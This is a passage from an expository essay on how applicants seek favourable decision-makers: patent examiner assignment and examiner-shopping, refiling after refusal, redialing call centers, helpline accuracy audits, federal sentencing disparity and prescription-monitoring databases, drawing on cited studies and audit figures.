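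All of these estimates depend on how the patent office assigns applications to examiners. In *Patent Examiner Specialization*, Righi and Simcoe (2017) tested whether assignment is random, using data on 2.7 million US patent applications and more than 12,000 examiners. The office divides technology into over 150,000 subclasses. If supervisors assigned applications at random within an art unit, each examiner's share of the unit's applications in any one subclass would be close to her share of all the unit's applications.

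Patent applications were often not assigned to examiners at random. In about a quarter of their tests, Righi and Simcoe got a result so extreme that random assignment would produce it only about once in a hundred tests. Examiners specialize, most in biotechnology and chemistry and least in computing. Supervisors may match applications to examiners' expertise, and examiners may also trade applications among themselves.

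An examiner can look lenient because she specializes in a subclass where most inventions deserve a patent, which makes her grant rate high whatever her standards. To measure this effect, Righi and Simcoe tested how well an examiner's grant rate on her other applications predicted the result of a new one. An examiner whose rate was one standard deviation above average (a typical distance from the average) was about 16 percentage points more likely to grant the new application than an average examiner. When they compared only applications in the same subclass, the gap fell by a tenth, to just under 15 points.

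Most of the measured leniency therefore remains after the correction. The correction is larger in biotechnology and chemistry, and differences within a subclass could reduce the estimate further. It would be a more serious problem if supervisors steered especially valuable or broad applications to particular examiners, but Righi and Simcoe found no sign of this.

Examiners who are one standard deviation more specialized also have grant rates about 4 percentage points lower, perhaps because knowing a field makes it easier to find the relevant prior art. Applicants in fields with specialists therefore face tougher examiners on average, even though no one intended to treat them differently.

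### Steering a file before assignment

If supervisors match files to expertise, an applicant may be able to influence the match. American applicants must disclose any prior art they know of that bears on whether they deserve a patent. They list it in an information disclosure statement and can file more statements later.

Barber and Diestre (2022), in *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner‐shopping?*, argue that firms time their citations of earlier patents to get a lenient examiner. The patents an application cites influence which examiner gets it, so a firm that wants a particular examiner can cite patents she has reviewed to make the application look like the kind she handles.

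The data cover 9,763 applications from 2000 to 2006. In the first statement, which firms send before the office has chosen an examiner, they were more likely to cite patents that lenient examiners had reviewed. They tended to hold back patents that tough examiners had reviewed until a later statement, after the examiner was assigned. This is targeted choice, like filing in Amarillo, except that a citation improves the odds of getting a lenient examiner without guaranteeing it.

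Barber and Diestre find that the firms that shop for lenient examiners are those that face patent thickets (dense webs of overlapping patents) and are developing technologies of high strategic importance. These firms have the most to gain from an approval. They do this mainly in fields where patent lawsuits are rare. Lenient examiners usually grant weaker patents, which opponents are more likely to challenge and courts are more likely to cancel, but that weakness does the owner little harm where few people sue. Barber and Diestre warn that such fields fill up with weak patents as a result.

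Firms may cite some patents late for innocent reasons. A firm's lawyers may not know about a patent until another country's patent office or a competitor brings it up. A careless firm may put off the whole search, especially in a field where nobody is likely to sue. But carelessness should delay citations to lenient and tough examiners' patents equally, so it doesn't explain why firms delay citations to tough examiners' patents more.

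Specialization is a better alternative explanation. A firm naturally cites the patents closest to its own invention first and adds those from neighboring fields later. If examiners in the neighboring field are stricter, the same pattern appears even if the firm didn't plan it. Barber and Diestre's best evidence against this is that the pattern is concentrated among firms with a lot to gain and little to lose, but those firms may also work on different technologies from other firms.

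The strategy can't work in an art unit where the supervisor assigns applications by the last digit of the serial number, because citations then have no effect on which examiner in the unit gets the application. It can work only where someone considers the technology before assigning the application, and Righi and Simcoe's tests suggest that many units do this. Even there the gain may be small. If choosing citations cleverly gave a firm an extra 20-percentage-point chance of getting an examiner one standard deviation more lenient than average, instead of an average one, its chance of a patent would rise by only about 3 percentage points.

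Information about examiners isn't hard to find. PatentAdvisor, a commercial tool, labels the toughest examiners red, moderately tough ones yellow and the easiest green, according to the law firm Baker Botts. An applicant who gets a red examiner can use the label without shopping for a different examiner, for example to decide whether to accept narrower claims, pay for another round with the same examiner or give up.

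### Coming back after a refusal

Patent applicants rarely give up after a first rejection. The examiner usually starts by rejecting the application and listing its problems, and the applicant responds by amending her claims or disputing the objections. The examiner then either allows the application or issues a "final rejection". Even after a final rejection, the applicant can pay to request continued examination of the same application, or file a continuation, which is a new application that builds on the old one and keeps its filing date. The patent office can't permanently refuse an applicant who keeps paying the fees and responding.

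Successful patent applicants have often persisted after a rejection. Of the patents that Lemley and Sampat followed, 82 percent had been rejected at least once and 26 percent had received a final rejection. Only about 13 percent of all the applications were approved in the examiner's first decision, while 72 percent were approved eventually.

Repeated luck is unlikely to explain that rise. If each answer were an independent draw with a 13 percent chance of success, an applicant would need about nine draws to reach a 72 percent chance. Examiners spend only about 18 hours on an application over several years, which leaves little time for nine fresh examinations. This comparison overstates the case against luck, because many examiners routinely start with a rejection and expect to negotiate.

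Most applicants also keep the same examiner. In the earlier version of their paper, Lemley and Sampat checked a sample of 1,637 applications and found that the examiner changed in about 15 percent. In the rest, any approval after a rejection came from the examiner who had issued the rejection. Righi and Simcoe report that continuations also usually return to the examiner of the original application, and they excluded continuations from their tests for that reason. The patent office's habit of keeping the same examiner resembles the Michigan court's rule that a refiled case goes back to its original judge.

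That leaves three ways the same examiner might eventually approve an application. The applicant may have changed the file by narrowing her claims or finding a better argument, the examiner may judge the same file differently on another day, or the examiner may give in.

Most of these approvals probably went to applications that had changed, since applicants usually respond to a rejection by amending their claims. An applicant who first claims all folding chairs and ends up with a patent on one kind of hinge has received much less than she asked for, so it would be misleading to count her as someone who kept trying until the examiner said yes.

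But examiners may also sometimes give in. In the period Lemley and Sampat studied, examiners earned credit toward bonuses and promotion for the first answer and for closing a case, but not for further searching or for a final rejection. An applicant who keeps coming back therefore takes up time that earns the examiner no further credit until the applicant gives up or the examiner allows the patent.

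The office as a whole faces the same temptation. Frakes and Wasserman (2015), in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office grant too many bad patents?*, predicted that when money is short, the office would become relatively more willing to grant patents in technologies where applicants tend to continue after a rejection, because a grant keeps them from coming back. They interpreted their results as evidence that the office does favor granting for this reason. If so, applicants in those fields can benefit from persistence without improving their applications, because the office expects them to return.

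To measure exactly how many approvals were due to changed files, luck or exhaustion, researchers would need many refused applications that were resubmitted word for word. Patent applicants have little reason to do this, because an amendment gives them a better chance.

Disability claims raise the same question. A refused applicant can appeal or make a new claim later. The new claim may be stronger even if she writes the same words on the form, because she is older and her illness may have progressed. The rules treat age as something that makes it harder to move to other work, and they become more favorable to applicants at 50 and again at 55. A refusal at 53 and an approval at 55 may therefore both be correct.

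The estimate by Maestas, Mullen and Strand gives a rough ceiling on how many approvals a second examiner could add. The ceiling assumes that the 23 percent of applicants on the margin can get either answer, depending on the examiner, and that everyone else always gets the same one. A second examiner helps only applicants whom the first refuses and the second approves. If a marginal applicant has probability p of approval each time, this happens with probability p(1 − p), which is at most one in four. One unchanged reapplication by everyone refused would therefore add at most about 6 approvals per 100 original applicants. If far more people than that succeed on a second claim, most of them must have succeeded because something changed, unless examiners are also inconsistent from day to day.

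The asylum system automatically gives many refused applicants a second decision-maker. When an asylum officer doesn't grant a request and the applicant has no other right to stay, the case goes to an immigration judge who hears the evidence afresh. This second decision corrects some of the differences between officers but adds the differences between judges. An applicant who loses in court also usually faces a deportation order, a risk that Trosko's second phone call didn't carry.

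### Limits on asking again

The US Social Security Administration has tried to limit claimants' ability to seek out a favorable decision-maker or to try repeatedly for one. Claimants who lose at the earlier stages can have a hearing before an administrative law judge. If the agency scheduled the hearing by video, the claimant could insist on appearing in person. Some representatives reportedly did so after learning that the judge was strict, hoping to get a different one. In December 2011 the agency began withholding the judge's name until the day of the hearing.

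The agency later went back to naming judges in advance. A 2014 rule dealt with the problem by giving claimants 30 days to object to a video hearing, starting when the agency acknowledged their hearing request, which was generally before they knew who the judge would be. Having claimants choose before they know the judge protects the lottery as well as secrecy does, and they can still prepare for the judge they get. The patent office could do something similar with citations by assigning the examiner before anyone reads the applicant's list.

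A Social Security ruling from July 2011 generally makes claimants choose between appealing a refusal and filing a new claim for the same benefit. Before the ruling, a claimant could do both at once, and different decision-makers could reach opposite results. A claimant can still file a new claim once the appeal is over, and the ruling doesn't limit how many claims she may file one after another.

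In 2007 the patent office issued rules setting a stricter limit. An applicant could file two continuations and one request for continued examination, and would have to justify any more. A federal court blocked the rules the day before they were due to take effect, and the office withdrew them in 2009, so nobody could measure what their impact would have been.

The closest substitute is a simulation. *Screening Property Rights for Innovation* (Matcham and Schankerman, 2023) models the negotiation between applicants and examiners and fits the model to detailed records of examiners' decisions. In the model, limiting the number of rounds makes the office much better at separating good applications from bad ones. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which later attempts mostly add wrongful approvals. But simulated applicants respond as the model assumes, and real ones might respond differently,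 for example by filing several narrower applications at the start.

In January 2025 the office introduced a surcharge for continuations filed long after the earliest filing date they rely on: $2,700 after six years, or $4,000 after nine. It also raised the fee for a second or later request for continued examination to $2,860, nearly twice the fee for the first.

These amounts are small beside the value of an important patent. For a patent worth $3 million, a fee of $2,860 is worth paying if it raises the chance of approval by a tenth of a percentage point. The fees are more likely to stop owners of low-value patents, whatever the quality of those patents. The surcharge on late continuations also doesn't apply to most repeated draws, because it depends on the age of the original application, not on whether it was refused. A company that already has its patent pays the surcharge if it seeks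 further claims years later, while an applicant who files a continuation soon after a refusal doesn't.

The office has also done the opposite of giving applicants a second chance, by requiring a second approval. From about 2002, two examiners had to approve any patent related to a computer-implemented invention, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Study into Applications with Large Patent Families Raises Questions* (2025). In the earlier example of deserving and undeserving requests, requiring two independent approvals would cut wrongful approvals from 10 to 1 percent, but it would also cut correct approvals from 80 to 64 percent. A second examiner also takes time, and some people blamed the program for adding significantly to the office's delays.

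English planning law comes closest to a rule that distinguishes a revised application from a repeated attempt. Under section 70A of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, a local council may decline to consider an application for permission to build if it is similar to an earlier one and nothing significant has changed. This power applies only where, within the past two years, the government has refused a similar application or dismissed an appeal over one, or the council has refused more than one without an appeal. Section 70B lets the council decline a copy of an application that is still under consideration.

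A developer whom the council has refused once can therefore reapply, even with much the same plan, and the council must consider the application. The council can decline to consider it from the third attempt on, or from the second if the developer has already lost an appeal. In the earlier example, the third attempt is also the first to add more wrongful approvals than the number of wrongful refusals it corrects.

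The power is also optional, and officials will use it only if they recognize the earlier application and decide that the differences are minor. A developer can move a wall or remove one house and argue that the plan is new. The council can recognize a repeat application more easily than the patent office can, because every application concerns a particular piece of land and the council's own files contain the earlier refusals for that land.

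Until December 2023, an applicant in England could usually resubmit a refused planning application once within a year without paying again. The government ended that free resubmission, so a homeowner whom the council wrongly refused must now pay a second fee unless she appeals instead.

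## Test calls and routing data: redialing a call center

Frequent travelers call Trosko's method "hang up, call again", or HUCA. The travel blog post *This Is The Single Most Annoying Thing*, from Your Mileage May Vary, recommends it when an agent doesn't know how to help or doesn't want to. According to the post, some callers make an excuse to hang up, pretending that the dog is barking or that someone is at the door.

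Redialing can work because agents differ in what they know and how far they will stretch a rule, and a second call usually reaches a different agent. In a typical queue, the next call goes to whoever is free, so with 100 agents on duty, the chance of reaching the same one again is about one in 100.

### Set questions for many agents

Auditors test public helplines by posing as ordinary callers and asking many agents the same questions. For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors made 167 calls to the agency between February and May 2025 and asked up to five general questions. Agents answered accurately 17 percent of the time on individual taxes, 56 percent on benefits and 54 percent on business taxes.

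Those figures understate how well the agency handles its average call. The auditors also listened to a sample of the agency's own recordings. On individual taxes, agents answered general questions accurately 50 percent of the time and questions about the caller's own account 93 percent of the time. Only about a fifth of the calls agents answer are general.

Redialing helps only if agents disagree, and a low score doesn't show that they do. Agents who are right 17 percent of the time may disagree on every question, or they may all know the answer to the same one question in six and all get the others wrong. Even if they disagree, a caller would need about six calls on average to hear the right answer. The auditors' calls about individual taxes took 52 minutes each, including the wait, so six would take about five hours, and the caller still wouldn't know which answer to believe.

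The agency gives its agents little reason to take more care. Accuracy and completeness make up 9 percent of an agent's performance score, while call length and keeping to the schedule make up 45 percent.

The auditors also asked Charlie, the agency's chatbot, six tax questions, and it got two right. Other publicly available AI tools got five right, but six questions are too few to say how much better those tools are. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes Charlie as rule-based, so anyone who typed the same question twice could expect the same answer. In November 2025 the agency moved Charlie to generative AI, which can word its answers differently each time. According to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025), the agency reports about 90 percent accuracy in tests before the release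 but can't confirm that rate in real use.

### Colleagues who contradict each other

GAO has tested US helplines in the same way since the 1980s. GAO's *Tax Administration* describes 1,908 anonymous calls to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in 1988. The agents answered 36 percent of the test questions incorrectly.

Three later audits concern Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) covers the program's public helpline, and GAO's *Medicare Part D* (2006) covers ten companies that sell Medicare drug plans. GAO also tested the lines that doctors and other providers call with questions about Medicare policy.

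| Helpline | Calls | Questions | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines for doctors and other providers, 2004 | 300 | 4 | 4% |
| Public helpline, 2004 | 420 | 6 | 61% |
| Ten drug-plan companies, 2006 | 900 | 5 | 34% |

None of these audits counted an incomplete answer as accurate. The percentage in the last row leaves out 36 calls that never reached an agent. Redialing was close to pointless on the providers' lines, because at 4 percent accuracy, five calls give at most an 18 percent chance of hearing at least one right answer.

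The drug-plan audit is the most useful for judging redialing, because GAO asked each company each question 18 times and could compare agents who worked under the same rules. At three companies, some agents said company policy forbade them to name the cheapest plan, while their colleagues named one. When GAO asked which plan would cost least for a woman taking eight particular drugs, the agents' answers at each of five companies included every plan the company sold.

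The agency that runs Medicare called GAO's methods inaccurate and subjective, and it objected that call centers didn't have to provide annual costs. This is a fair reason to distrust the 34 percent figure, but it doesn't explain why one agent cited a policy that another agent in the same call center ignored. Of the findings in these audits, that inconsistency is the closest to what happened to Trosko.

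Redialing until someone says yes can also produce a false yes. One question was whether the company had a plan that a low-income woman could join without paying a premium. Agents answered correctly 34 percent of the time and incorrectly 31 percent of the time, and the rest gave no answer. Most of the wrong answers named a plan that would in fact have charged her a premium. A caller who redialed after every "I don't know" would soon have had an answer, but it would have had only about an even chance of being right. Trosko's second agent could book his ticket, but if a helpline agent wrongly promises a free plan, the company will still bill the caller.

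### What the routing of calls reveals

Routing data cover ordinary calls rather than test calls with set questions. When the phone system sends each call to the next free agent, every agent gets about the same mix of callers, much as random assignment gives each examiner a similar mix of files.

*Estimating causal effects of customer satisfaction on downstream metrics* (Orellana, Magga and colleagues, 2024) uses this method on calls about flight changes at LATAM Airlines in March and April 2023. The airline's callers choose a menu option, join a queue and get the first free agent certified for that queue. The assignment isn't quite random, because some agents are certified for several queues, and a rush in another queue can draw away the most skilled agents just when difficult calls come in.

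The researchers therefore compared only calls that began within the same 20 minutes. As a check, they looked at waiting times, which shouldn't depend on which agent picks up. The agent's identity explained 83 percent of the variation in waiting time over the whole period, but only about 1 percent within the 20-minute windows.

After a call, the airline asked customers whether the agent had solved their problem. Orellana and colleagues scored each agent by how often customers on his other calls reported a solution, much as researchers score examiners on their other cases. When that rate was 10 percentage points higher, the customer on a given call was about 6 points more likely to report a solution. Who answers the phone therefore affects whether a caller's problem gets solved.

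The agent who answers also affects whether a customer calls again. Of the customers who said the agent had solved their problem, 18 percent called back within 24 hours, compared with 40 percent of those who said he hadn't. Part of that gap may reflect differences between customers, since an angry one may give a worse rating whatever the agent does. Using only the differences that chance routing creates, Orellana and colleagues estimate that solving the problem cuts the chance of another call by about 66 percentage points. That estimate applies to calls whose outcome depends on the agent, and it assumes that agents influence redialing only through whether they solve the problem.

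The survey probably misses many people who redial on purpose, because it comes at the end of the call and a caller who makes an excuse to leave has already hung up. Customers who called again within a day had been offered the survey on 33 percent of their calls, compared with 57 percent for customers who didn't.

The LATAM data are also a poor measure of leniency. A customer may report that a problem wasn't solved because the agent was incompetent or because the agent correctly refused a refund, and may report that it was solved because the agent was skilled or because the agent bent a rule. An earlier study by Huang and Sudhir, which Orellana and colleagues cite, used the assignment of agents at a credit card company to measure how satisfaction affects loyalty, and didn't measure leniency either.

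### How often a no becomes a yes

None of these audits or routing studies counts how often a second call turns a refusal into a grant. Trosko's ticket and the stories on travel sites are anecdotes. The Your Mileage May Vary post refers to numerous accounts in which the next agent solved the problem within minutes, but doesn't say how many there were in which the next agent also refused. People probably write about repeat refusals less often.

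To measure the success rate, testers would have to ask for something that agents may grant or refuse, such as a fee waiver, and repeat the request in the same words after every refusal. A company could measure the rate from its own records if agents logged their refusals. LATAM's data already link many repeat calls. Customers often call back from a different phone, especially when the first call solved nothing, so Orellana and colleagues grouped customers who had used the same numbers, including relatives calling about one family's trip.

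### The first agent who can't say yes

Some companies limit what redialing can achieve by giving the first agent little authority. A University of Minnesota summary describes research on this arrangement by the marketing scholar Yi Zhu, published in *Marketing Science*. In the model, a customer who wants more than the first agent can offer has to go through the time and frustration of reaching a manager, which the researchers call a hassle cost.

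Hassle enters the stopping rule the same way a fee does. Suppose reaching a manager takes $20 worth of a customer's time. A customer with a 60 percent chance of recovering $100 should go ahead, since the attempt is worth $60 on average. With the same chance of recovering $25, the attempt is worth only $15, so she should give up even though her complaint is just as sound. Someone who invents a $100 complaint and has a 10 percent chance of success should also give up, since the attempt is worth $10. In the model, hassle therefore deters small claims as well as illegitimate ones, and the company saves money on both.

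Hassle burdens some customers more than others. The researchers suggest that women, African Americans and Latinos may face more of it. They also suggest that companies selling mainly to customers who rarely escalate could restrict their first agents further, raise prices and lower quality. Companies that depend on long-term customers have a reason to make redress easier, though they would probably charge more to pay for it.

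Even if no first-line agent can grant a request, agents can differ in whether they transfer the caller to a supervisor. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, received nearly 250 complaints about IRS phone staff between January and May 2024. According to TIGTA's *Limited Testing Shows Taxpayers Generally Received Courteous and Professional IRS Telephone Service* (2025), some callers asked for a supervisor but were not given the chance to speak to one. Redialing might connect them to an agent who will transfer them.

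### Scripts

Companies and agencies have several ways to make a second call less rewarding, and the audits contain evidence on one of them, scripts. Agents on Medicare's public helpline type keywords into a computer and read a prepared answer. GAO found that when a single script clearly answered the question, agents answered correctly in 81 percent of calls.

Answering another question required two scripts. The caller asked whether her mother, who had three sources of income, qualified for a $600 credit toward prescription drugs. The mother qualified because some kinds of income don't count, but the general script omitted those exclusions, and only 20 percent of calls produced the right answer. A daughter who called five times would have had a 67 percent chance of hearing the right answer at least once, so redialing could have corrected the agency's mistake.

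The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scripts, because the question about the credit was also harder. Agents can also misread a script. One agent found the rule that a wheelchair user needs adequate "trunk strength", meaning upper-body strength, and told the caller that Medicare required enough room in the trunk of the car. The agency didn't routinely test its scripts on agents or callers before using them.

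GAO's *Tax Administration* (1992) reports that IRS accuracy on test questions rose from 63 percent in 1989 to 88 percent in 1992, and credits a standard reference guide and more attention from management. Because both changed together, the guide's separate effect is unknown. The difference between GAO's and the IRS's scoring is too small to account for the 25-point rise. For 1989, GAO's *Tax Administration* (1990) reports 67.2 percent accuracy from GAO's own scoring of 577 test calls, compared with the agency's 62.8 percent for all 14,876.

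The more accurate agents are, the less a caller can gain by redialing for a different answer. If agents are right 63 percent of the time, two chosen at random will give one right and one wrong answer on at most 47 percent of questions. At 88 percent accuracy, that falls to at most 21 percent.

### Caps, notes and the same agent again

The audits and the LATAM study didn't test whether the other countermeasures reduce redialing, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on evidence from elsewhere.

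If agents' waivers are capped at $50, a request for $200 will be refused on every call, but the outcome of a smaller request still depends on who answers. Requiring a supervisor's approval for larger amounts leaves those decisions to fewer people, who may differ less. But a supervisor who checks only approvals never sees wrongful refusals, and in the asylum offices, grant rates still differed widely even though every decision was reviewed.

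Shared case notes let the second agent see the first refusal if the first agent wrote it down and the second one reads it. The notes should also record why a call ended. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recordings of IRS calls from early 2025. In 22 of them, the call dropped, the agent disconnected it, or a promised transfer never happened, so the caller had good reason to call again. IRS policy requires notes on holds and on calls lost through a faulty connection, but not on other disconnections, so the next agent may be unable to tell whether a caller was cut off or hung up after a refusal. TIGTA recommended notes on every kind of disconnection. The IRS agreed, but it plans only to remind employees of the existing procedures.

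Sending repeat callers back to the same agent would copy the Michigan court's rule for refiled suits. A company would first have to recognize the caller, who may be using another phone, and the agent may be busy or off shift. Callers to the Canadian tax agency already waited an average of 31 minutes for any agent in the 2024–25 fiscal year. The rule would also keep a caller with an agent who doesn't know the answer, unless the caller could ask for a review by someone else.

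## Before-and-after studies of common standards and linked records

A script makes two phone agents more likely to give the same answer, and a case note lets the second agent know about the first call. Courts, doctors and consulates have used common standards and linked records on a larger scale for decades. Researchers have compared results before and after some of these took effect.

### How precedent binds

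In the US federal courts, precedent works mostly from the top down. The Supreme Court binds every lower court on matters of federal law, according to Georgetown Law's *Which Court is Binding* (2025). Federal appeals courts usually decide cases in panels of three judges. In important cases, all the judges of a court may sit together, and their decision then binds its panels. Trial judges must follow the appeals court for their region.

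A federal trial judge's decision doesn't bind judges in other districts, colleagues in the same district, or even the same judge in a different case. The Supreme Court stated this rule in a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), which the legal research company Alexi reproduces. Some judges have claimed otherwise. The Volokh Conspiracy's *District Court Opinions Precedential Within the Same District?* (2010) discusses an Ohio ruling in which a federal trial court called itself "bound" by its own earlier judgments. The ruling cited a 1927 case that mentioned only "comity", a courtesy between judges, which the judge in that case didn't extend.

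Precedent therefore does little to reduce differences between trial judges until someone appeals and a higher court rules on the point. Similarly, one patent examiner's approval doesn't oblige a colleague to approve a similar application, although both must follow the courts.

Lawyers can still argue about whether a binding precedent applies to their case. Schafer (2018), in *Federal Law Federal Courts and Binding and Persuasive Authority*, teaches law students to recognize a binding case and to work around one that hurts their client. The usual method is to distinguish the case by showing that its facts differ in a way that matters. Suppose an appeals court has ruled that a landlord who sends no list of damage must return the deposit. A landlord who sent an incomplete list can argue that the ruling doesn't cover him, and two trial judges may disagree about whether he is right. The Alabama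 lawyers could try to distinguish *BellSouth* too, because it didn't involve a dismissal under Rule 41.

Nobody can easily measure how much a precedent narrows the differences between judges, because a new ruling also changes which disputes people bring to court. Sentencing guidelines are easier to study because they took effect on a known date, many courts assign the cases they cover to judges at random, and sentences are measured in months.

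### Sentencing before and under the guidelines

Before 1987 a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and hardly anyone could review the choice. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes an experiment from the 1970s in which 50 federal judges in the New York region received identical case files. In one case the strictest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose three years. The experiment probably exaggerated the disagreement, since a later reanalysis attributed much of the difference to judges' different assumptions about when the parole board would release the defendant.

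Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which led to binding guidelines from November 1987. Judges had to place each offender in a table of 258 boxes according to the seriousness of the crime and the offender's criminal record. Each box gave a sentencing range whose top was only 25 percent above the bottom. A judge could go below the range if the prosecutor requested it to reward a defendant who had helped to convict others. Otherwise, a judge could leave the range only for circumstances that the guidelines hadn't adequately considered.

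Anderson and colleagues analyzed 77,201 cases from 26 court offices between July 1981 and December 1993. They kept only offices where each judge had received about the same mix of crimes, as a lottery would produce. They also drew on interviews with court clerks, some of whom drew judges' names from a deck of cards shuffled in the dark. Their measure of the gap between judges was

expected gap = average of |A − B| ÷ average sentence,

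where A and B are the average sentences of two judges in the same office. In 1986–87 the gap was about 17 percent, or 4.9 months on an average sentence of 29 months. In 1988–93 it was about 11 percent, or 3.9 months on an average of 35.

Two judges with identical habits would still have different average sentences, because one would by chance get more serious cases. Anderson and colleagues' model corrects for this. Without the correction, the estimated gap between judges in 1986–87 would have been 31 percent.

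Judges also tended to stay harsh or lenient over time, which makes a judge's reputation useful to a shopper. Up to 1986–87, the correlation between a judge's severity in one two-year period and the next was between 0.70 and 0.75, where 1 would mean the judges kept exactly the same relative positions. Under the guidelines, the judges differed too little for a reliable estimate of this correlation.

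*Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) also found that disparity between judges declined. The judge's identity accounted for 2.32 percent of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24 percent in 1994–95. Those percentages are small because crimes differ far more than judges do, but a defendant who gets the stricter of two judges still spends extra months in prison.

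The guidelines may not have caused the whole decline. The biggest drop came in 1988–89, when judges sentenced about half of newly filed cases without the guidelines, because the crimes predated them or because courts were still deciding whether they were constitutional. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the minimum sentences Congress enacted for drug crimes in 1986 contributed substantially. When they compared the same judges in 1986–87 and 1989–90, leaving out the transition year, the gap fell only from about 17 to 13 percent, a change that chance could explain.

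The study also measures the sentences judges announced, not the time people served. Before 1987, the parole board had its own guidelines and may already have evened out some of the differences.

The guidelines also moved discretion to people earlier in the process. A drug sentence depended on the quantity, so an undercover agent who decided how much to buy helped decide the sentence. Prosecutors controlled the rewards for cooperation, which judges gave in 8.5 percent of cases in Connecticut and 49.3 percent in eastern Pennsylvania in 1994. Average sentences also rose, and critics complained that judges now had to treat different offenders alike. A smaller gap between judges does not show that their sentences are right, since they can all make the same mistake.

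### After the guidelines became advisory

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. In *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, both decided in December 2007, the Court told appeals courts to defer to trial judges who departed from the guidelines and let judges depart because they disagreed with the guidelines' policy. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) linked sentencing records to judges and kept 270,334 cases from courthouses that passed a test for random assignment of cases to judges.

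The second and third columns below give the extra months a defendant received from a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average. The last column gives how much more likely, in percentage points, a judge one standard deviation more lenient was to sentence below the guideline range without a prosecutor's request.

| Period | All prison sentences | Without mandatory minimums | Below-range sentences |
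|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003: binding | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 to January 2005: binding, with stricter review | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 points |
| January 2005 to November 2007: advisory | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 points |
| December 2007 to September 2009: advisory, with deferential review | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 7.4 points |

The values in the first column double, but about half of the increase came before *Booker*. In cases with no mandatory-minimum charge, the spread at the end of the period was about the same as just before the decision. The last column is better evidence that the legal change mattered. Differences between judges shrank when appeals courts reviewed departures strictly, and more than doubled once the guidelines were advisory and review was deferential. A common standard seems to work better when someone checks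 departures from it.

If judges' severity follows a bell curve, as Yang assumes, the expected gap between two judges is about 1.13 times the figures in the first column. That gap therefore rose from about 3 months to 6. Anderson and colleagues put it at 4.9 months before the guidelines existed, but the comparison is rough because they counted acquittals and probation as sentences of zero, while Yang counted only people who went to prison.

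The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014), covers almost 400,000 defendants and also reports a doubling. Judges appointed after *Booker* appeared less attached to the guidelines than colleagues who had once been bound by them. Prosecutors couldn't pick the judge, who was assigned by lottery, but they seemed to choose when to charge mandatory minimums based on which judge had the case.

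The differences kept growing after Yang's data end. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared judges in 30 cities by how far their average sentences were from the guideline minimum. The gap between the highest and lowest judge in a city averaged 18.2 percentage points in 2005–07, 23.7 in 2007–11 and 27.6 in 2011–17. This gap grew in 25 of the 30 cities over the whole period, although more slowly after 2011. It ranged from 6.9 points in Oklahoma City to 63.8 in Philadelphia. This measure exaggerates ordinary differences between judges, since one unusual judge can double it.

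*The New Lawlessness in Sentencing* (Meixner, 2026) describes a 2025 amendment that removed from the sentencing guidelines all guidance on a defendant's background, such as a traumatic childhood or untreated mental illness. The old guidance told judges to disregard these factors in most cases. Each judge now decides how much weight to give them, so defendants have a new reason to care which judge they get.

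### Prescription databases that doctors may or must consult

Guidelines make decision-makers more alike, while linked records leave their differences in place but let each of them see what happened elsewhere. The best-studied example is patients who visit several doctors to collect opioid painkillers. Unlike Trosko, these patients keep visiting doctors after one has agreed to prescribe.

Nearly every US state has a prescription-monitoring database. Pharmacies report the controlled drugs they dispense, and doctors can look up a patient before writing another prescription. In the early programs, these checks were voluntary and few doctors made them. States such as Kentucky and New York later required them.

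States made these changes at different times, which allowed Buchmueller and Carey (2018), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, to compare states that adopted a database or a duty to consult it with other states over the same years. They measured changes in opioid use among people with Medicare drug coverage. This comparison removes the effect of national trends, such as growing alarm about opioids, as long as opioid use would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups of states.

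Databases that doctors were free to ignore had no detectable effect. Where doctors had to consult them, the share of opioid users who got the drugs from five or more doctors fell by about 8 percent, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15 percent. The effects were stronger in states that required a check in most circumstances than in those that required one only when the doctor was suspicious, because doctors who check only on suspicion miss practiced shoppers who try not to arouse it.

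The drop was 8 percent, so most shopping evidently continued. Medicare records also omit prescriptions that patients pay for in cash, so some of the apparent decline may come from patients who switched to paying cash.

Later work found two side effects. The first is that doctors may prescribe less because checking the database is a hassle. *Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2024) studied Kentucky's mandate and looked separately at patients with no history of opioid use. The database contains no opioid history for these patients, so if doctors prescribe less to them, the likely reason is the trouble of checking. The paper attributes much of the overall fall in prescribing to that trouble. An airline that made agents read a long call history before waiving a fee might likewise grant fewer waivers to everyone, including first-time callers with good reasons.

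The other, more serious side effect was a rise in heroin deaths after states made the checks compulsory, which Kim (2021) reported in *Must-Access Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and the Opioid Overdose Epidemic*. People who could no longer get pills from another doctor could still buy more dangerous drugs from a dealer. Whether linking records helps therefore depends partly on what people do after being turned away.

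### Asylum claims and visa applications in several countries

The same problem arises across borders in Europe, where someone refused asylum in one country can apply again in another. Since 2003 the EU has used a fingerprint database called Eurodac to detect this. Several countries outside the EU, including Norway and Switzerland, also take part.

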